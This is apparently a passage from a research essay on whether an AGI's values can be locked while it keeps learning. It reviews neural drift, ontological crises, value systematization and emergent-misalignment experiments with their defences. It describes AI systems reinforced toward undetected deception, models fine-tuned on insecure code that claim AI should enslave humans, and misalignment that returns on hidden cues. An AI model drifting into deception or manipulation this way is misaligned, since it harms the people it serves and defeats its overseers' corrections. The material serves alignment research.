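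Drift is therefore probably real in some regions, but its speed varies widely. Its cause matters for an AGI because software needn't copy the random turnover of biological synapses. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* contrasts random turnover with an explanation in which experience drives the changes. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes theories that attribute drift to continued learning, including one in which storing new memories unavoidably alters the patterns for old ones. If those theories are right, an AGI that never stopped learning would probably drift too. But the evidence is mixed, since when two of Driscoll's mice learned new cues, the code changed faster within a session but no faster from day to day.

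### Steadier codes for value

The regions most involved in value may drift less, as the 40-week recordings of the orbitofrontal circuit for choosing between juices suggest.

Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, followed 371 neurons in another part of the prefrontal cortex while eight mice learned which odours predicted sugar water or another reward. Models of the neurons' responses, fitted to the third training session, also predicted activity in the first two sessions better than chance. This is encouraging, but three sessions are too few to rule out drift over months. Wang and colleagues found that a signal for an odour's positive value appeared only temporarily in the orbitofrontal cortex during learning, but persisted in the medial prefrontal cortex. The temporary signal seems to conflict with the stable juice circuit,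 though the two tasks were very different.

Evidence from the striatum, where Byrnes places much of the value function, is harder to obtain. In *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals*, rats carried electrodes for more than three months, but the researchers could follow striatal neurons for only 7.4 days on average, and 1.7% of them for a month. *Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) cites evidence that the striatum's responses are relatively stable.

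A value signal can stay stable while the weights behind it change. If its inputs drift, the signal may be stable only because those weights keep changing.

### Drift that a readout ignores

Some changes in a code leave a fixed readout unaffected. Suppose a critic adds up the activity of two units with a weight of 1 on each. If the activities change from 6 and 2 to 3 and 5, the total is still 8. The directions in which activity can change without affecting the total make up the readout's null space. With hundreds of neurons, the null space of a single readout contains all but one of the dimensions in which activity can vary.

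Driscoll and colleagues found that a readout fixed on one day still did better than chance weeks later. They explained this by noting that neurons often gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but only about 5% switched to the opposite preference. Readouts that used more neurons also worked better.

*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation on data from four of the mice, using readouts of position, speed and heading. The drift disrupted the readouts less than random drift would have, but part of it still affected them, and their errors grew with time. A single set of weights fitted to many days at once worked fairly well, though not as well as weights fitted to each day.

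Training a valuation on many past versions of the code may not prepare it for future drift. When Schoonover and colleagues trained their classifier on several earlier days together, it did no better on later days. Rule and colleagues fitted their weights to the same span of days on which they tested them, which a designer can't do for future drift because the data don't exist yet.

### Small corrections to the readout

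Rule and colleagues also calculated that weight changes of about 12–25% per session would be enough to keep up with the drift, matching readouts fitted to each day separately. They consider changes of this size realistic for synapses.

They then tested a simple learning rule that could make such changes:

new weight = old weight + α × error × activity

The error is the difference between, for example, the mouse's true position and the readout's estimate of it. Each synapse's update depends only on its own activity and the shared error. In one mouse, with 144 neurons recorded over 12 days, this rule did about as well as weights fitted to all the days together.

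The mouse can get the error for position by looking around, but the obvious source of the error for value is reward, which makes it harder to lock values. Suppose drift has weakened the AGI's valuation of deception from −8 to −4, and the reward function gives +2 for undetected deception. The reward error is 2 − (−4) = 6, so the update pushes the valuation up towards 2, when the designers wanted it back at −8. Correcting drift with reward is ordinary value learning, and designers who block it to protect the valuation from flaws in the reward function also leave the drift uncorrected, so the valuation fades.

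### Codes that repair themselves

Rule and O'Leary looked for a way to correct a readout without outside feedback. In their simulations, 100 input cells encoded a position, and a readout cell responded most strongly to one position. They gave the input cells new responses one at a time, 200 times in all, enough to replace the whole code twice.

With fixed weights, the readout cell's response weakened, but at first the cell still responded most strongly to the same place, much as the cosine rule predicts. The researchers then let the cell raise its sensitivity to compensate. This worked for small changes, but eventually the cell responded strongly to a random new place. Similarly, if designers noticed an AGI's values fading and simply multiplied them all by a larger number, they might give it a strong liking for something arbitrary.

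The simulations worked better when the readout used its own activity as a training signal. Suppose ten input cells respond to a place, each contributing 1, so the readout's total is 10. One cell stops responding to the place and an eleventh starts. The total falls to 9, which is still enough to identify the place. A Hebbian rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The eleventh cell is active whenever the readout is, so the rule raises its weight until the total is 10 again. After ten such replacements, none of the original inputs remain, but the readout still responds to the same place, whereas with fixed weights its total would be 0.

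This process also makes small mistakes, which build up because nothing outside the readout corrects them. Readouts lasted much longer when many of them shared a stable internal model of how their activities normally fit together. If one readout became inconsistent with the others, the model could correct it. Rule and O'Leary suggest that the brain might keep such models in its less plastic circuits, but experiments have not yet tested this.

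The method also needs rehearsal. If too much of the code changes before the readout is next active, the readout can no longer detect the concept it used to detect. An AGI would have to think about deception often enough to keep disliking it. And because the readout is trained on its own output, it would preserve a bad valuation just as reliably as a good one.

### Constant values from changing weights

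If the world model's code drifts, a valuation's weights may have to keep changing for the valuation to stay constant. In the two-unit example, the weights −0.8 and 0 originally gave deception a value of −8. After the code had rotated by 60°, the weights would have to be about −0.4 and −0.7 to give the same value. A learning rate of zero would prevent this change, and elastic weight consolidation would penalize it. Preference weights in an agent with successor features have the same problem if the features come from a learned code.

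Designers could instead freeze the part of the world model that the critic reads, but then that part could no longer learn. To let it keep learning, they could store examples with their intended values, such as a plan to deceive someone with a value of −8. The AGI would regularly run these examples through its current world model, and the designers would adjust the critic's weights until its outputs matched the intended values. This is gated updating, with the stored examples as the only permitted training data. Rule and O'Leary mention that engineers already recalibrate brain–machine interfaces to keep up with changes in neural activity. The method would keep the AGI's judgments of the examples constant, but wouldn't guarantee that its judgments of anything unlike them stayed the same.

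### Probes carried to later versions of a network

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran a similar test on language models using probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. He trained probes on four base models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one a chat model and the other trained on another model's written reasoning.

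The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked almost as well as before. Tsatsos found that a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 88–93% of the time in the base models, and this changed by −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points in the successors. In the models trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88–98% of the available separation between the two kinds of request, more than the 82–86% predicted by the cosine rule. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

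The scores were less reliable than the ranking. On a separate set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the models trained on written reasoning. A critic needs accurate scores as well as a reliable ranking, because an agent has to weigh its aversion to deception against its other goals.

Probes can also stay accurate through long stretches of early training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used them to predict how well unfinished models would do on benchmarks. One kind of probe, trained after 400,000 steps, still scored about 0.74 after 2.6 million steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score of another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56 in a different model.

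These results are more encouraging than those from the piriform cortex, but they don't show what years of continuous learning would do. Tsatsos also wanted to test models trained only by reinforcement learning, which would be closer to a brain-like AGI, but the available ones had barely changed from their base models.

He found that the size of the rotation was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly found that when probes were moved between models, a closer match between the models' codes didn't make the probes work better. Designers would therefore have to test a locked valuation directly on examples after each round of learning.

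They would also have to test the AGI's own critic, not just a probe that reads the same code. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how language models represent a text's authorship before and after the later stages of training. Probes trained on one version and applied to the other lost little accuracy while the models were reading the text, but the models' own use of the information had changed. A probe might likewise show that an AGI still recognised deception even though its critic had stopped counting it as bad.

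## When the concepts that values refer to change

Suppose an AGI's only final preference is to do what its user, Anna, wants. At first, its world model represents her as a rational agent with one consistent set of wants, so the goal is clear. Then the AGI learns more psychology and finds that Anna wants a cigarette but also wants to be someone who doesn't smoke, and that her wants change with her mood and company. The AGI's preference still has the same weight, but "what Anna wants" no longer has a single meaning. Byrnes used this goal in *My AGI Threat Model* as an example of an ontological crisis, in which a change in an agent's concepts leaves its goals unclear.

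An ontological shift is harder to handle than representational drift because the concept itself changes, not just how it is encoded. The concept of Anna's wants, for example, splits into several. An agent can also stop believing that the thing a concept refers to exists. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world.

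Concepts can also merge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He reasoned that there is then no sharp boundary between one's future self and other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about one and not at all about the other.

### Carrying a utility function across

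Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treated the problem formally. His agent has an old model of the world and a utility function U, which gives a number to each state in that model. When the agent adopts a better model, U says nothing about the new states. De Blanc therefore looks for a mapping, φ, from new states to old ones:

utility of a new state = U(φ(new state))

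The mapping can be probabilistic. If a new state counts as 50% one old state and 50% another, its utility is the average of their utilities.

A good mapping lets each model be used in place of the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc's program searches for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that bring these indirect predictions as close as possible to the direct ones. It also compares what the two models predict the agent will observe.

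He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs, with probabilities rounded. The last column adds a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

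| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over well, and the agent still goes to the right-hand end. But that goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. With the other goal, the new middle square is worth half as much as the square to its right, and it isn't clear that the agent "really" wanted this.

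The mapping isn't unique either. The program found several mappings when it started from different random values, and no small adjustment could improve any of them. De Blanc kept the one that predicted best, but two mappings could predict equally well and still lead to different utilities. His method would then provide no basis for choosing between them, since it doesn't take into account what the agent cares about.

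In Anna's case, suppose the old model had two states, "Anna gets what she wants", worth 1, and "Anna doesn't get what she wants", worth 0. The new model has "Anna gets a cigarette" and "Anna gets help to quit". If φ maps each new state half to one old state and half to the other, both new states are worth 0.5 and the AGI is indifferent between them. Locking U doesn't help, because the choice now depends on φ, and φ depends on the world model, which has to keep learning.

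De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

### Concept extrapolation

Byrnes uses "concept extrapolation" for the problem of extending a concept to situations unlike the ones where the agent learned it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers this problem the main danger of stopping an agent from learning desires. A concept like "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that usually go together. In a new situation, an action may fit some of them very well and others badly. For example, would it be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out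 of their faith? New technology could raise much stranger questions.

A person would think about such a case from several angles and notice how each possibility felt. Byrnes isn't sure what an AGI with locked desires would do, since that depends on its code. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also drop the confused concept and build new ones, which would start with a value of zero. "Flourishing" would still be locked at 100, but no plan would contain that concept any more, so the AGI would be indifferent.

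Byrnes thinks people underestimate this danger because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good". When someone asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they are partly asking whether they like it, so the concept seems to extend correctly to anything they can imagine. An AGI without human social instincts would only check how well the future matched a pattern.

One could object that language models already answer such questions sensibly. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases aren't really new to the models. By contrast, today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. A commenter added that the Egyptian might be appalled that hardly anyone worships Ra, so it isn't obvious that people extend their values well to a world that new either.

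In his 2021 essay, Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, so people have given it more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, roughly the view that everything is conscious to some degree. When it applies its existing values to this new worldview, it no longer values human lives more than the lives of ants.

This could happen without any change in a preference weight. Suppose the AGI gives a weight of 10 to each conscious being it saves and −10 to each one it kills. A plan that saves one person and kills 1,000 ants scores 10 as long as the AGI thinks ants aren't conscious. If it comes to think they are, the same plan scores 10 − 10,000 = −9,990.

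The AGI in Byrnes's story was still updating its value function, so leaving values unlocked doesn't prevent such a shift. The AGI might learn to favour people again if its reward function rewarded that, but it could do great harm first. A fully locked AGI wouldn't have that chance to recover.

As an AI learns more, it could also lose a concept that designers rely on for safety. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that this could happen to "manipulation". If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's free will instead of Ahmed's. But this treats free will as having no causes. An AGI that understood people very well would see that all their wishes have earlier causes, including honest advice, and its world model might no longer contain a distinction between advising and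 manipulating.

Byrnes reviewed existing attempts to define manipulation precisely and found none that he could use. One proposal is to penalise an AGI for any change it causes in what people want, but even telling people true facts can change what they want.

### Noticing that a concept has splintered

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. His slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian communist in the 1980s who is also a Yugoslav nationalist. This person has strong preferences, but they don't cover what happened within a few years, when Yugoslavia broke up and loyalty to Croatia became very different from loyalty to Yugoslavia.

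Armstrong focuses on the step from one imperfect model to the next, because nobody has a perfect model or a complete moral theory to aim for. A value splinters when several natural ways of extending it give the same answers in all the old cases but different answers in new ones. While Anna asked only for things she was later glad to have, "give her what she asks for" and "give her what she'll be glad of" led to the same actions. The two rules lead to different actions when she asks for a cigarette that she'll later regret.

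More detail doesn't always splinter a value. If the AGI learns that Anna likes two slightly different kinds of tea, both readings still agree.

A designer could build an AGI that keeps several readings of each value and compares them whenever its world model changes. If a plan satisfied some readings but not others, the AGI would act cautiously or ask a person. This is more useful than having it ask about everything, since people's time is limited. But the AGI can only compare readings it has thought of, so this wouldn't catch every case. Asking also works only if people know the answer, and Anna may not know whether she would rather smoke or quit.

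### Values that change through reflection

An agent can also reorganise its values by thinking about them, without receiving any reward. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. In his main example, utilitarianism, someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict.

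In Ngo's account, the agent weighs simplicity against conservatism, by which he means keeping the values it already has. This can lead to a more generous morality, as when people extend their concern to strangers. But someone who valued honesty for its own sake might decide it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever lying is useful. An AGI that valued having emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people in general.

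Ngo mentions a low learning rate as one possible source of conservatism. But he warns that how far a network's weights have moved is probably a poor measure of how much its values have changed. The agent might keep most of its goals but change which are ends and which are means.

One commenter doubted that an agent would do this. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob for their own sake may work to improve the whole economy, but only to help the two of them. The commenter thought people lose track of this distinction but an ideal agent wouldn't. Ngo replied that a broader concept often changes the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, and evolutionary theory changed what that idea meant. Similarly, someone who has never systematised their values may have no answer to what counts as lying.

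If both are partly right, a lock would block only some of this process. Suppose honesty has its own locked preference weight. The AGI may conclude that honesty is merely a means, but that conclusion can't lower the weight. But it might also conclude that a misleading statement isn't a lie if every word is true. That would change its world model, which the lock doesn't cover.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could prompt a language model to reflect like this. Its goals may conflict, as when being helpful means being less than honest. It may meet a situation in which human preferences are unclear, or its developers may encourage it to reflect. A change in its concepts could also prompt reflection. For example, a model that valued conscious welfare might decide that consciousness, as people usually think of it, doesn't exist. It could then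 keep valuing the old concept, find a new one to value, or conclude that nothing matters. A model with lasting memory could carry its conclusion into all its later work.

Ngo agrees that his account is very speculative. A 2026 follow-up, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, still lists experiments on realistic goal shifts as future work.

### Why people usually cope

People go through many ontological shifts and mostly stay recognisably themselves. A philosopher who decides that consciousness is an illusion usually still cares when someone is in pain. Byrnes suggests that people manage this partly by keeping their old concepts alongside the new ones. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, which means his intuitive picture puts it at the wrong distance. He could still calculate routes to the moon at NASA, because he would use a different model for that work.

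An AGI might keep two sets of concepts in the same way, but Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring. If the AGI planned with its accurate model of people, and the concept of manipulation existed only in its intuitive model, its dislike of manipulation might have no effect on its plans. People do something similar when they learn to influence others and call it inspiration or leadership.

People can also consult their innate reactions when a case is new. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay saw no reason why an AGI couldn't do the same. It probably could, if its designers gave it something like human social instincts. But the designers would have to unlock the AGI's values so that each reaction could change them, and any flaw in the artificial instincts could then change them too.

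Human values may also be hard to copy into a single concept that can be locked. The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a human value isn't one concept, one plan or one piece of brain. Someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that soon fades, because nothing draws them back into the ways they used to spend time together. Locking the value of "my friend" might preserve that warmth without the shared habits that keep the friendship going.

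### Concepts that survive a better theory

Some concepts should survive almost any improvement in an agent's world model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved which ones have a guarantee. Consider two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Temperature meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.
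- Once one knows the temperature, the details of one region reveal nothing more about the other.

Suppose a new theory makes the same predictions about both regions, and its own hidden variables explain everything that connects them. Whatever those variables are, they determine the temperature, because they must carry all the information the regions share, including the temperature. The proof also shows the converse, that among concepts that explain the connection between the regions, only those that meet the first condition are certain to survive.

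This helps with one of de Blanc's examples, in which an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature and then switches to a quantum model where atoms aren't basic objects. The agent should still be able to find temperature in the new model. But the theorem doesn't provide the translation, and many situations contain no concept that meets both conditions.

Human flourishing probably doesn't qualify. You can't tell from a person's health how their friendships are going, so you can't work out the whole of a life from any single part. Byrnes considers the search for precise concepts "not obviously doomed", but he knows of none that would be both safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting the world from other AGIs. The concept would have to stay precise in any future the AGI could bring about, and the AGI's own inventions might change which concepts are natural.

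Wentworth is more hopeful about manipulation. In a comment on Byrnes's 2026 essay, he argues that a general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and that the parts working on these must not take over one another's goals, or the whole system would stop working. Any capable AGI would therefore need some internal version of non-manipulation, and different AGIs might arrive at the same one. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts, since someone drying a sweater for an evening out keeps the evening in mind. Wentworth admits that his argument leaves open what the shared concept would be.

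### What a lock would have to allow

A designer can't forbid all changes to values, because an AGI would then have unclear goals after its first important discovery. When "what Anna wants" splits into new concepts, the lock on values has to let the AGI assign values to them. One safeguard would be to require the AGI to keep its ranking of plans it has already judged. The AGI that converted to panpsychism would fail this test, because it used to prefer saving a person to sparing 1,000 ants and no longer does.

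The lock also has to let the AGI settle questions that its old values left open, such as whether to help Anna smoke or quit. The old rankings can't settle these, so the answers have to come from people or from something like innate reactions. This could work through gated updating, in which the AGI may revise a value only when its interpretations of that value conflict and a person approves the change.

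Designers must also be able to correct mistakes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same whether or not updates sent through designated channels could change its goal. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking a correction. But the definition doesn't cover changes that come from the AGI's own reading, because a philosophy book, for example, isn't a designated channel.

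By contrast, the lock should block changes in final preferences that come only from reward, such as a new desire to flatter people. It can leave the AGI free to value new means, like the smaller laser.

The hardest changes to classify are those that overturn an old ranking for a good reason. Locking in the common values of the 17th century would have preserved the acceptance of slavery. If the AGI became convinced that ants matter, it might be right, and its designers would have to decide whether to let it act on that belief. They would probably need the AGI to explain its reasons, and they would be relying on it to do so without manipulating them.

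## Attempts to keep values fixed while language models learn

A language model has no separate critic, and the same weights hold its facts, its skills and anything that works like a value. This makes it a poor stand-in for a brain-like AGI, but it is much easier to measure. Researchers can train many copies of one model on different examples, then ask every copy the same questions hundreds of times. These experiments measure values as shown in behaviour, mostly in the model's answers.

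### A narrow skill that changed much else

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to claim that AI should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

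The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Its rate depends heavily on the questions. It was only 6% on a longer list of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The code alone was therefore not enough to change the model's values. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

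Stopping training early doesn't look like an easy remedy. Betley and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps. Copies trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps. They were still getting better at their task then, so stopping would have left the skill only partly learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

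### Why the change spreads

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, still describes the cause as an open question. One explanation is that the model already has a general representation of a reckless or malicious character, and bad examples push it towards playing that character everywhere. Nadaf's results support this. Three copies of a model, fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had shifted internally in nearly the same direction. The similarity between these shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

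Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree with Nadaf in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between models. Instead, bad answers were more likely when the question was close to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The average correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Nadaf's account might give a designer one structure to keep fixed, but if Li and colleagues are right, each new lesson threatens whichever values lie near it.

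Nadaf also tried to keep the structure fixed, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once with a note that the speaker was reckless and once with a note that the speaker was careful. The difference in the model's activity gave a small set of "persona" directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking these directions in one of two ways.

Removing the persona directions from the model's activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But removing the persona directions also kept the model from learning to give the bad advice. Blocking weight updates along these directions instead let the model learn most of this narrow behaviour but barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it.

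The second method is the closest test so far of freezing the parameters that carry values, and it did not work, possibly because a layer can produce new activity in a direction with its existing weights if its inputs change. Nadaf had slightly more success by blocking the weight directions that misaligned copies had used. This reduced the model's leaning towards misaligned answers, though the statistical evidence was borderline. It also reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50 on Nadaf's scale.

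That is an awkward drawback for an AGI, whose world model has to represent dishonest people to predict them. However, the results come from one author and one model, and the two main tests aren't exactly comparable because they trained different sets of weights.

### Five defences and their costs

A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model wants it to learn their task while keeping its values. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to do this, mainly on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

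- A KL penalty makes it costly for the model to give different probabilities from the original model on the training examples.
- A feature penalty does the same for differences in internal activity.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training and takes it away afterwards. Training then has less reason to push the weights that way.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so bad answers don't require a change in its usual character.
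- Interleaving mixes ordinary, well-behaved answers into the training data, in this case 5% extra.

The researchers also tried choosing the extra answers more carefully. They looked for answers that were likely under an aligned model but unlikely under misaligned ones. An answer with an average prediction error of 1.0 in the aligned model and 1.5 in the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. An answer with errors of 1.0 and 1.05 scores 0.05 and is less useful. They then removed refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent.

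The first two columns of the table are averages over four sets of bad examples (code, law, medicine and security) for the smaller Qwen model. A high figure in the second column means the model still learned what the examples taught. The third column is accuracy on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and − have swapped meanings. The last column is accuracy on ordinary mathematics after reinforcement learning, for a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 66.3% beforehand.

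| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Swapped arithmetic | Ordinary maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | not tested |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
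| Interleaving, random answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, chosen answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | not tested |

The KL penalty protected the model's values but also kept the model from learning that a plus sign could mean something else. The penalty restrains any change in behaviour, whether it comes from a new value or a new fact. This fits Byrnes's objection that such penalties hinder unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty may interfere only with lessons that contradict old ones, because it did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew.

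Persona steering worked best when the model learned from written examples, but it ruined reinforcement learning, probably because the model then learns from its own answers and the steering spoils them. The direction of steering matters too. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training adjusted the weights to compensate.

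Interleaving with chosen answers did best overall, and it is the only successful defence that leaves training otherwise unchanged. Training can still change every weight, while regular examples of good behaviour keep the values roughly in place. The method resembles using stored examples to correct representational drift. About 13% of the model's answers to general questions were still incoherent, compared with 4% under persona steering and 18% with no defence. Most of the scores come from single training runs.

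A low rate of misalignment on general questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models can seem aligned after inoculation prompting, or after further training on harmless data, and still misbehave when a question contains cues from the original training. For a model trained on insecure code, a question formatted like a coding task might be such a cue. The old values then return only in some contexts, much as an extinguished fear returns when an animal is put back in the cage where it was shocked.

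### Looking for a separate store of safety

Designers could protect a model's values more directly if those values occupied their own part of the weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training, and took the main directions of change as a candidate "safety subspace".

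They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. In the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, this raised accuracy at mathematics from 0.61 to 0.73, and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the candidate directions were specific to safety, filtering the update with them should have removed the harm and kept the gain in mathematics. But filtering with half of the directions kept about a third of the gain in accuracy and two-fifths of the rise in harmfulness. Filtering with random directions kept about a quarter of the gain and a fifth of the rise, so the candidate directions were no better at separating the harm from the mathematics.

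The researchers may have picked the wrong directions, so they compared the weight changes from different kinds of training. The changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from training on mathematics. One would expect them to overlap most with the changes from safety training, which affects the same behaviour in the opposite way. In models that had received only safety training, the safety changes also overlapped most with those from mathematics. Apparently the shared directions are those in which a change of any kind has a large effect.

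Ponkshe and colleagues also tested internal activity and found no separate region for harmful prompts. Tsatsos's probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, but the two results may be compatible, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the strongest patterns of activity and a probe can rely on a weak one. A model may also recognise harm in one place while its tendency to avoid harm is spread over many. Ponkshe and colleagues studied only linear subspaces, so values could still be separate in a more complicated way that nobody has yet found.

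Freezing whole layers may do little to preserve a model's behavior on old tasks. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) examined an earlier proposal to freeze the lowest 30% of a model's layers while it learns new tasks. Freezing kept the model's internal representations largely intact, but the model still reliably stuck to an old task for only the first 2.9 tokens (pieces of text) of an answer, compared with 2.8 without freezing. The elastic penalty on important weights did little better, at 3.5 or less. These tests concern tasks such as sorting customer requests, not values. If values behave similarly, though, freezing the lower layers would do the reverse of what a designer wants, by preserving the part that resembles a world model and leaving the values free to change.

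### When a model's values settle

If values settled at a particular stage of training, a developer could take special care at that stage and worry less afterwards. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

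Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. The models mostly picked up the tone of the examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

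Preference optimisation with standard data usually changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They suspected that the effect was small because the better and worse answers in standard data usually differed in style rather than position. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalises straying from the earlier model, again had almost no effect, though the effect grew when the researchers weakened the penalty.

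The models' values had therefore not become fixed after a critical period. They stayed the same because the training data did not favor a change or because a penalty limited it, and they changed when the data clearly favored different values. A position on immigration is a fairly shallow value, though, and a neutral answer may show only that a model has learned to avoid the subject.

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, propose that more capable models will eventually settle by themselves. They compare today's models to children who readily imitate anyone, and expect a later phase, like the end of adolescence, in which goals and preferences become hard to change. Their test of this idea is small. They fine-tuned four models to behave like a "Cautious Scientist" and measured how steadily each one refused requests when prompts tried to sway it:

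steadiness = 1 − 2 × average distance of each refusal rate from the mean rate

If a model refuses 90% of the time under one prompt and 10% under another, the mean is 50%, each rate is 0.4 from the mean, and the steadiness is 0.2. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the steadiness is 0.9.

The results varied by model, without a clear trend in size:

- In Llama 1B, refusals rose, collapsed and partly recovered.
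- Gemma 2B went from 47% to 64% steadiness within 20 steps, then drifted back to about where it started by step 75.
- Llama 3B rose from 17% to over 80%, but it was also adding more disclaimers, and its internal activity hardly moved towards the new persona.
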